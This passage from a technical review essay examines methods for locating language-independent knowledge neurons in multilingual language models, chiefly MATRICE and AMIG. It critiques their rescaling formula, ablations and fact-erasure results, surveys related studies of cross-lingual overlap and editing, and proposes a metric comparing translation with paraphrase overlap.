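This has the same form as the consistency-aware score in *Knowledge Localization*, which used weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The main text doesn't give the weights for MATRICE. With only three or four wordings per language, the estimate of spread is very rough.

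The next step rescales the scores, because a model may know a fact better in some languages than in others. If $s_j$ is the neuron's score in language $j$, the formula is

$$\bar{s}_j = \frac{s_j - \min_k s_k}{\max_k s_k - \min_k s_k}$$

MATRICE then rewards a high mean and penalises spread again, this time across the languages:

$$S = \beta_1\,\mathrm{mean}(\bar{s}_1, \dots, \bar{s}_L) - \beta_2\,\mathrm{sd}(\bar{s}_1, \dots, \bar{s}_L)$$

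It keeps the neurons whose $S$ is above a fraction $\tau$ of the highest $S$ for that fact. Unlike AMIG, it doesn't require a neuron to pass a separate threshold in every language.

### A problem with the rescaling

As printed, the rescaling formula uses each neuron's own minimum and maximum across the languages. This discards the size of the scores. A neuron that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in three languages gets 1, 0.875 and 0, and so does one that scores 0.009, 0.008 and 0.001.

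Rescaling each neuron across languages also works against the neurons the method is meant to find, because every neuron gets a 0 for its weakest language and a 1 for its strongest, even if the two barely differ. The table compares this with rescaling within each language, which uses the minimum and maximum across neurons. The table's scores use weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and assume that the strongest neuron in each language scores 1 and the weakest 0.

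| Scores in three languages | Rescaled as printed | $S$ as printed | $S$ if rescaled within each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 1, 0.875, 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.009, 0.008, 0.001 | 1, 0.875, 0 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0/0 | undefined | 0.63 |

The printed formula ranks a neuron that hardly matters in one language above one that matters almost equally in all three, and it is undefined for a perfectly language-independent neuron.

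The threshold wouldn't help much either. With seven languages and the same weights, the highest possible $S$ is about 0.50. A neuron whose seven scores are pure noise would average about 0.25, so it would typically pass any threshold below half the top score. A search using the usual threshold of 0.2 or 0.3 times the top score could select a large part of the model.

The printed formula may well be a notation mistake. In their summary of the algorithm, Cao and colleagues normalise the scores "for each language", which fits the other version, as does their reason for rescaling. However, *One Mind, Many Tongues* has not been revised since it appeared in November 2024. The *AMIG* repository by heng840 describes scripts for finding and editing the earlier method's shared neurons but none for MATRICE, so there is no good way to tell which formula produced the results.

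### Which step matters more

Cao and colleagues tested MATRICE on multilingual BERT, mGPT, LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. When they suppressed or amplified the neurons it identified, the answer's probability consistently moved in the expected direction, and the effects were larger than with AMIG. In rare cases, randomly chosen neurons had the largest effect. They suggest that these random sets happened to include very influential neurons, or neurons that matter only in the language tested.

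They then removed one step at a time. Without the paraphrase step, they located neurons from one query per language. Without the language step, they used all the paraphrases but intersected the languages' sets, as AMIG does. These are the shares of the full method's effect that remained, averaged over suppressing and amplifying:

| | mGPT | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the paraphrase step | 84.0% | 86.5% | 84.5% | 82.5% |
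| Without the language step | 91.5% | 93.5% | 92.5% | 90.5% |

The paraphrases matter more in every model. This fits the evidence from English that one wording does not reliably identify a fact's neurons, although averaging over more queries would also reduce ordinary noise. If Cao and colleagues measured the effect on the same queries they used to find the neurons, the full method also had an advantage because it used all of those queries.

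More surprisingly, intersecting seven languages preserved over 90% of the effect. Cao and colleagues argue that AMIG does worse because intersecting many languages leaves too few neurons. If so, replacing their language step with an intersection should have reduced the effect by much more than 7% to 10%. Comparing the number of neurons in each set would test this explanation.

### What happened when they erased facts

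To erase a fact, Cao and colleagues set the weights of its shared neurons to zero. They measured the result with three percentages. Reliability is presumably the share of target queries that the model then got wrong, and generality is the same for paraphrases. Locality is the share of unrelated queries to which the model still gave the same answer as before. The results are averages over the seven languages:

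| Model | Neurons erased | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | Random | 34.16 | 29.94 | 5.94 |
| | AMIG | 42.04 | 37.23 | 7.66 |
| | MATRICE | 57.05 | 51.44 | 8.46 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Random | 40.85 | 35.81 | 7.10 |
| | AMIG | 50.29 | 44.53 | 9.16 |
| | MATRICE | 68.23 | 61.52 | 10.12 |

MATRICE scores best on every measure, and the methods rank in the same order on the other two models. But mGPT's locality of 8.46 means that 91.5% of its answers to unrelated queries changed. This undermines the claim that the edit removed one fact in all languages. A model that no longer gives most of its original answers will fail to name the capital of Ireland in English, Finnish and Korean, whether or not the three languages share any neurons.

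The damage is also much greater than in the same team's work on paraphrases. Here, 90% of LLaMA 3's unrelated answers changed, compared with only half in the paraphrase work, even when the team erased the union for an inconsistent fact. Cao and colleagues say that good results in several languages require editing a relatively large number of neurons, and that a lower threshold lets in noise that harms other facts. They don't report how many neurons they erased.

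The model's failure rate on the target queries was 23 percentage points higher with MATRICE's neurons than with an equal number of random ones, and slightly fewer unrelated answers changed. So the damage doesn't explain all of the failures, and the method does seem to find neurons with some connection to the target facts.

Still, the figures are hard to reconcile. Erasing random neurons should disturb target and unrelated queries about equally often, since nothing connects those neurons to the target. In mGPT, erasing them made 34% of the target answers wrong but changed 94% of the unrelated ones. Some of this gap could arise because an unrelated answer counts as changed even if it was wrong to begin with, and wrong answers may be easier to change. If AMIG's intersections leave too few neurons to have an obvious effect, it is just as odd that erasing them changed 92% of the unrelated answers.

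Averages over languages also don't show whether the same facts are lost in each language. In mGPT, MATRICE's reliability was between 51% and 60% in each language, which could mean that the same half of the facts disappeared from every language or that different facts disappeared from each. The share of facts lost in all seven languages could be anything from 0% to 51%, and would be about 2% if the losses were independent. To show that the neurons are language-independent, Cao and colleagues would need to report this share for edits that leave nearly all unrelated answers intact.

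### Replacing an answer in every language

Cao and colleagues also tried to replace facts by swapping answer embeddings in the neurons' weights, as Dai and colleagues had done. They always used the embeddings of the English words. In their example, LLaMA 3 originally completes "Allan Peiper was born in ___" with "Alexandra", and after the edit it answers "England" in all the languages. For the edited facts in English, reliability was as follows:

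| Neurons updated | mGPT | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.70 | 56.01 | 61.35 | 48.53 |
| AMIG | 47.27 | 49.80 | 50.38 | 36.32 |
| MATRICE | 69.60 | 80.66 | 82.28 | 61.98 |

In all four models, randomly chosen neurons beat the ones AMIG selected. The comparison is partly unfair to AMIG, because Cao and colleagues made the random sets the same size as MATRICE's, which may be much larger than AMIG's.

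The more important result is that editing random neurons made the new answer the top prediction for about half of the facts or more. This never happened when Dai and colleagues made the same kind of edit to a few random neurons in BERT-base. The most likely reason for the difference is that Cao and colleagues changed a great many neurons. If enough of them push the output towards "England", the model will give that answer to almost any query, including the one about Allan Peiper. That would also explain why at least 83% of the unrelated answers in English changed.

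AMIG's average reliability over the seven languages is the same for erasing facts as for replacing them, to two decimal places, in three of the four models (47.40, 50.29 and 35.86), even though the two experiments gave different results for each language. The averages are very unlikely to match by chance, so one of the two sets of results may contain an error.

### Correcting answers and learning new ones

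In another experiment, Cao and colleagues took queries that the models got wrong in Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean, doubled the activations of the shared neurons and counted how many answers became correct. For Finnish queries about what someone is a member of, LLaMA 3's accuracy rose from zero to 45%, compared with 28% using AMIG's neurons.

Attribution uses the correct answer to choose the neurons, so the experiment only shows that amplifying them can bring out an answer the researcher already has. Correcting the answer to the Finnish query with neurons found from the English query alone would be much more useful, and it would be better evidence that the two languages share those neurons.

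Cao and colleagues also trained the models on facts that were new to them, changing only the shared neurons. In English, LLaMA 3 then answered 98% of the new queries and 86% of the queries it had answered correctly before. Training the whole model gave 100% and 75%, and training random neurons gave 64% and 72%. This looks like an advantage for the shared neurons, but it didn't carry over well to other languages. In Korean, training the shared neurons left the model able to answer 44% of the new queries and 39% of those it had answered correctly before.

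It is also odd to look for the knowledge neurons of a fact the model doesn't know. The search can return neurons even when there is no stored fact, as in Niu and colleagues' grammar experiment.

### Later editing methods

Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that the same fact generally activates a shared set of neurons in different languages (*Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, 2024 preprint, published 2025). Their method, LU-LAFNs, locates these neurons and updates them to change the fact in several languages at once. They report the best editing results on two benchmarks, Bi-ZsRE and MzsRE. MzsRE covers 12 languages, according to *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026).

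That finding is about activation, which is weaker evidence than attribution because the neurons Dai and colleagues chose by activation overlapped heavily even between unrelated facts. Comparing the neurons of different facts would show how much of the sharing between languages is specific to a single fact.

Other methods can edit facts well in several languages without locating language-independent neurons. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) introduces LangEdit, which restricts the direction of each weight change so that edits in different languages interfere less. The paper reports that an edit in one language can still spread to languages not used for editing. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* combines edits made separately for each language.

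Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, class LU-LAFNs among workarounds that route updates through an external cache or mask some parameters. If an editor stores the new fact in a cache, we learn little from its success about where the model kept the old one. They study the more basic question of why an edit made only in English often fails in other languages.

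One study edited facts using three established methods that rewrite part of a feed-forward layer. After edits to Llama 3.1 8B with one of these methods, AlphaEdit, the new answer became more likely than the old one for 97% of facts in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. This is a lenient test, since the new answer doesn't have to be the model's top prediction.

Verma and colleagues' analysis involves the neurons directly. The "key" in their equations is the vector of a layer's neuron activations, $k_1$ for the English query and $k_2$ for its translation. For ROME, the simplest of the three methods, the share of the English edit that reaches the translated query is

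$$\alpha = \frac{k_1^{\top} C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^{\top} C^{-1} k_1}$$

The matrix $C$ describes which activation patterns are common in general text, and its inverse gives those patterns less weight. If both languages activated the neurons identically, $\alpha$ would be 1. For German, $\alpha$ peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, while for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer.

Even a perfect match between the activations wouldn't be enough. An English edit pushes the layer's output in one direction, $r_1$, while the translated query may need a different change, $r_2$. Verma and colleagues split $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$, which is $\gamma r_1$, and a part at right angles to it, $r_2^{\perp}$. The squared gap between the change needed and the change delivered, relative to the size of the edit, is

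$$\frac{\lVert r_2 - \alpha r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.3, $\alpha$ is 0.08 and the last term is 0.81, the gap is 0.86. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.3 would only reduce the gap to 0.81. Verma and colleagues found that the last term was the main obstacle across the languages and methods they tested. When they trained the model to bring its representations of different languages closer together, $\alpha$ rose substantially, but the edits transferred only somewhat better.

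A neuron can therefore be active for a fact in both English and Korean and still be a poor place to edit it, because the two languages may need different changes to the neuron's output. This makes one of MATRICE's results more puzzling. Cao and colleagues added only the embedding of the English answer, yet report a reliability of 82.15% in Korean for LLaMA 3, almost the same as the 82.28% in English. Under their definition of reliability, the model should have had to produce the Korean word. If they also accepted the English word, the edit may have made the model output "England" in the middle of a Korean sentence.

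## How much of a fact's neuron set survives translation

AMIG and MATRICE look for neurons that a fact shares between languages, but neither method shows what proportion of the fact's neurons these are. Suppose the queries for Ireland's capital in English, French and Japanese each give a coarse set of 20 neurons, and two neurons appear in all three sets. Saying that the fact has language-independent neurons could then mean several things:

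- Some of its neurons recur in every language. This is true, because two of them do.
- Most of its neurons recur in every language. This is false, because 18 of the 20 in each set don't.
- The recurring neurons hold the fact. The sets can't tell us this, because the same two neurons might also appear for the capital of France.

The intersection can only support the claim that some neurons recur. It contains the same two neurons whether each language's set has 20 or 200, and it doesn't compare the fact with any others. It can also hide sharing between languages. If the sets were {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, every pair of languages would share a neuron, but the intersection of all three would be empty. To measure how much survives translation, researchers have to compare the whole sets, one fact at a time.

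### Independent, shared and transferred facts

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba made such a comparison in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*. They tested multilingual BERT and XLM-R on mLAMA's 53 languages, then examined multilingual BERT's neurons in the 30 languages where it did best, using only facts that it answered correctly.

They ranked neurons with PROBELESS rather than integrated gradients. PROBELESS scores a neuron by how far its activation for one fact is from its average over other facts with the same relation. This measures how unusual the neuron's activity is, not how much it contributes to the answer, but it should at least exclude neurons that respond equally to every query about a capital.

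The average Jaccard overlap between a fact's top 50 neurons in two languages was 0.24 across all language pairs, and 0.21 for English and Chinese. At 0.24, about 19 of the 50 neurons are the same, whereas two random sets would share less than one. So the sets are clearly related, but most of the neurons change. Neighbouring languages didn't consistently share more neurons than distant ones.

Riemenschneider and Frank found less overlap between languages for concepts. Any two languages shared about a sixth of the 500 neurons most selective for a concept (a Jaccard overlap of 0.09).

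Zhao and colleagues distinguish three types of fact:

| Type | Active neurons in different languages | Training text in the language |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Different | Not part of the criterion |
| Shared | Similar | Mentions the subject and object together |
| Transferred | Similar | Doesn't mention them together |

The paper gives no cut-off for "similar", and one fact can belong to two types. For a query about where William Pitt the Younger worked, English and German had similar neurons, and so did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed. It would be more accurate to assign a type to a fact in a particular pair of languages.

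To separate shared from transferred facts, the team searched Wikipedia, multilingual BERT's training text, for passages containing both names in a fact. If the model knew a fact in a language whose Wikipedia had no such passage, it might have learned the fact from another language. But many of these facts were easy to guess. "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega" contains its own answer, and Go Hyeon-jeong's name suggests that her native language is Korean. Only the remaining facts, such as *Crime & Punishment* first airing on NBC, are good candidates for transfer. The paper charts the guessable and remaining facts by language but gives no totals for the three types.

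Even the remaining facts probably include mistakes. One of the Afrikaans examples is that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, and it's hard to believe that the Afrikaans Wikipedia never mentions the two together. The paper also doesn't report any check of whether the neurons for these facts match those in another language, so the label "transferred" rests mostly on the text search.

### Neurons that are active in all ten languages

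In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) translated each input into ten languages. For each input, they sorted neurons by whether their activation at the last token was above zero in all ten languages, several, one or none. They worked mainly with BLOOMZ-7B, and their inputs included 348 facts about capitals.

Far fewer neurons were active in all ten languages for the facts than for the study's other two tasks. In one of those tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, 9.9% of the neurons were active in all ten languages and another 13.4% in some but not all, so about 42% of the neurons active in any language were active in every language.

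This difference could come from how the prompts end rather than from facts depending more on language than other tasks do. The team recorded activation only at the last token, so prompts with the same final punctuation could share more neurons for that reason alone. The prompts for capitals end with a word such as "is", which changes in translation, while those for the other tasks end with a question mark or with "Answer:".

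Almost no neuron stayed in the same category for all 348 facts, which suggests that whether a neuron is shared depends on the fact. But this test is very strict, since a neuron with a 99% chance of being in its usual category for each fact would have only a 3% chance of staying there for all 348.

Switching off the neurons shared by all ten languages cut accuracy on the German version of the sentence task from 41.8% to 3.5%. This is far below chance for a task with three possible answers, so, as with the keystone neurons, the damage is too broad to show that these neurons hold particular facts.

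### Shared middle layers and shared late neurons

A better control for the content of a fact comes from Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*. They compared the vector at the last token of a query in different languages, using 2,619 facts, LLaMA 2 7B and a small BLOOM model. They measured the cosine similarity for three kinds of pair:

- the same fact, such as the capital of Canada in both languages
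- two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain
- two facts with different relations, such as the capital of Canada and the official language of Spain

In LLaMA 2, the similarity for different relations dropped at around layer 9. The similarity for Canada and Spain stayed high until layer 12, and the similarity for the same fact peaked at around 0.8 and stayed high until about layer 28. So between layers 12 and 28, the vectors carried information about the particular fact in a form that the languages shared. After layer 28, the vectors became more specific to each language.

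This is surprising because AMIG and MATRICE find many of their language-independent neurons in the last layers, and *One Mind, Many Tongues* reports this for LLaMA 2 7B itself. The results can both be right, since languages can share a few neurons in layers where the overall vectors diverge. Still, the late position of these neurons is another reason to suspect that they steer the output in general, as Balogh's do.

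As with paraphrases, different neurons could produce similar vectors. Punctuation also affects this measure. Every query ended with a translation of "The answer is:", and the team attributes the high similarity in LLaMA 2's early layers to the shared colon. English–Chinese and English–Japanese pairs were exceptions because Chinese and Japanese use a different colon character.

### Pooling neurons over a hundred questions

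In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025; preprint 2024) compared sets of attributed neurons for six school subjects and six languages in Llama 2 7B. They found more overlap between subjects than between languages. Overlap was greater between Chinese and Japanese than between less closely related languages. However, these comparisons may not directly measure sharing between languages.

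They made every question multiple choice, so the model only had to answer with a letter. For the language comparison, they took 100 questions from mLAMA in each of Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Japanese and Russian. They summed each neuron's attribution scores over three prompts and applied the usual threshold.

Many of the resulting neurons appeared for unrelated questions, so the team reduced their scores. If $|C|$ is the number of questions and a neuron appears in the sets for $m$ of them, they multiplied its score by

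$$\log\frac{|C|}{m+1}$$

They kept the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each question, then removed "common neurons", which appeared for more than 30% of the questions. This left about 15 neurons per question. Some of the common neurons promoted option letters, and others promoted punctuation or the names of months.

Filtering out the common neurons made the selected set much more specific to the language questions. Before filtering, doubling the selected neurons' activations raised the probability of the correct answer by 607% for the language questions and by 55% for unrelated ones. After filtering, it raised them by 249% and 7%. This is good evidence that coarse sets in a 7-billion-parameter model contain neurons that matter for almost any question.

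But the filter also gives language-independent neurons less weight because they recur across languages. Suppose the weighting uses all 600 language questions and the same fact appears in each language. A neuron selected for that fact in all six languages has a weight of log(600/7), while one selected in a single language has a weight of log(600/2). The shared neuron's score is therefore multiplied by a weight that is 22% lower.

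The more basic problem is that Chen, Dejl and Toni pooled the neurons for all the questions in a language before comparing languages. Two invented facts show what this can hide:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Ireland | {a} | {b} |
| Capital of France | {b} | {a} |
| Pooled set | {a, b} | {a, b} |

The pooled sets are identical, but neither fact keeps its neuron when translated. Pools can also differ even when every fact's neurons are stable, if the questions in each language cover different facts. The results therefore show which languages tend to use the same neurons across many questions, but not whether one fact's set survives translation.

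### What else changes in translation

Even a fact-by-fact comparison would mix the effect of language with several other effects. The capital of Ireland illustrates them:

| | English | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The capital of Ireland is ___ | La capitale de l'Irlande est ___ | アイルランドの首都は___です |
| Answer | Dublin | Dublin | ダブリン |
| Multilingual BERT's accuracy on all mLAMA facts | 19.1% | 12.7% | 1.3% |

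Translation changes the answer token. A neuron in the last layer that directly promotes "Dublin" may not promote "ダブリン", so some neurons would change even if the model recalled the fact in the same way and differed only in how it wrote the answer.

Some of the overlap between languages may come from names that are spelled the same. "Dublin" is identical in English and French, so a neuron that merely promotes this word could look language-independent. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this when some facts involving the name "Google" activated similar neurons in English and Chinese. Shared characters might also explain part of the overlap between Chinese and Japanese. A useful check would be to compare the French query about Ireland's capital with the English one about James Joyce's birthplace, since they concern different facts but have the same answer.

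**A model may split the answer into several tokens.** Suppose it splits "ダブリン" (Dublin) into "ダ" and "ブリン". If researchers score only the first token, they find neurons that promote "ダ", which also begins the Japanese names for Dallas and Damascus. Scoring only the first token can also make a wrong answer look correct. When *Lost in Multilinguality* asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, the model answered "South America" instead of "Antarctica", and the two Chinese names start with the same token. The paper therefore judged the complete answer. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over all the answer's tokens, which avoids relying on the first one but can make neurons that matter for only one token harder to detect.

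**The model may not know the fact in every language.** As with paraphrases, wrong answers can change the neuron set, so low overlap between English and Japanese could arise because the model doesn't know the fact in one of them. Keeping only facts that multilingual BERT knows in all three languages would avoid this problem, but it would leave at most 1.3% of the Japanese queries.

Multilingual BERT's measured accuracy tended to be lower in languages whose answers had more tokens, with a correlation of −0.81 across languages. For single-token answers, its accuracy was 15.3% in both Japanese and Italian, but only 126 Japanese answers were single tokens, compared with 1,675 in Italian.

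Multiple-choice questions solve part of this problem, because the answer can be the letter "B" in every language. Chen, Dejl and Toni used them for a different reason, to study long answers. But the search also finds neurons for option letters, which researchers then have to filter out.

### Questions answered in only some languages

Newer and much larger models also answer some factual questions correctly in only some languages. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 783 questions in 12 to 42 languages. GLM answered 491 correctly in at least one language, but only nine in every language tested. For Qwen, the figures were 425 and six. The questions were deliberately obscure, so both models would presumably do better on well-known capitals.

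Bandarkar and colleagues used this inconsistency to look for the parts of a model that matter for a question. In these models, each feed-forward layer is divided into 128 small networks called experts, and the model uses eight of them for each token. GLM also has one that it always uses. For each question, they looked for experts that the model used more in languages where it answered correctly. They first subtracted each expert's average use in each language and excluded experts that many questions relied on.

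In over 40% of cases, switching off about 20 of some 6,000 experts stopped the model from answering correctly. Making the filter for general-purpose experts less strict raised both this failure rate and the rate measured after shuffling which experts belonged to which question, so some of the damage would have affected any question.

This experiment comes closer to testing whether shared parts hold a fact than intersecting neuron sets does, because it compares success with failure and then intervenes. But an expert contains many neurons, and English and Japanese could use different ones in the same expert. The experiment also left out the first and last few layers, so its results can't explain the shared neurons that AMIG and MATRICE find near the output.

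### The missing comparison with paraphrases

A 20% overlap between the neurons for an English query and a French one is low only if two English wordings of the same fact share much more. If the two wordings also share only 20%, translation changes the set no more than paraphrasing does, but if they share 80%, translation replaces most of the neurons that paraphrasing leaves in place.

The average overlap between languages in multilingual BERT was 0.24, almost the same as the 0.23 implied by Huang and colleagues' results for English paraphrases in GPT-J. The match may well be a coincidence, because the two studies used different models, facts, set sizes and ways of selecting neurons.

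There seems to be no published study that compares translations with paraphrases using attributed neurons of the same facts. The closest is by Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, who studied questions about culture in Gemma 2 2B. They used transcoders, which are networks that replace a feed-forward layer with a list of more interpretable features. They then mapped how strongly the features influenced one another and the answer, and compared the maps with a weighted version of Jaccard overlap:

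| What changed | Overlap |
|---|---|
| American to British English | 0.89–0.97 |
| Spanish from Spain to Spanish from Mexico | 0.66–0.70 |
| South Korean to North Korean | 0.06–0.38 |
| One language to an unrelated one, such as English to Chinese | 0.01–0.03 |
| The country in the question, with the wording in American English | 0.15–0.56 |

Translation into an unrelated language changed the maps much more than switching between varieties of one language did, and more than asking about a different country did. We would expect the opposite of the second result if content mainly determined the features.

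I wouldn't apply these numbers to knowledge neurons, though. American and British versions of a question may be almost identical, so they are a poor substitute for paraphrases, and the low Korean figures remain unexplained. The measure also compares connections between features, and if a random half of the features survived translation, only about a quarter of the connections would still have both ends. Cho and colleagues also don't describe limiting the comparison to questions that the model answered correctly.

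For a direct test, a researcher would take several wordings of each fact in both languages, keep those that the model answers correctly, and find a coarse set for each with the same cut-off. Four English and three French wordings would give six pairs within English, three within French and twelve between the languages. The researcher would then calculate the mean Jaccard overlap within a language, $J_{\text{within}}$, and between languages, $J_{\text{between}}$.

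The same calculation for pairs of different facts with the same relation gives two baselines, $B_{\text{within}}$ and $B_{\text{between}}$. These correct for neurons that the languages share but that aren't specific to the fact, such as the relation neurons that Liu and colleagues found. The share of fact-specific overlap that survives translation is then

$$R = \frac{J_{\text{between}} - B_{\text{between}}}{J_{\text{within}} - B_{\text{within}}}$$

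Suppose two English wordings of the same fact have an average overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.08 for different facts, and translations have an average overlap of 0.10, compared with 0.02 for different facts. Then $R$ is 0.08/0.13, or about 0.6. A value near 1 would mean that translation changes the neurons no more than paraphrasing does, and a value near 0 would mean that the neurons shared between translations have little to do with the particular fact. If the overlap between paraphrases is barely above its baseline, $R$ becomes unstable, and it would be better to report the four averages.

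The necessary queries already exist. RML-LAMA, the dataset from *One Mind, Many Tongues*, has several wordings per language, and MATRICE scores every neuron for each wording. *Sharing Matters* used at least three wordings per language for its 348 capitals. For either, most of the remaining work would be comparing the neuron sets before merging them.
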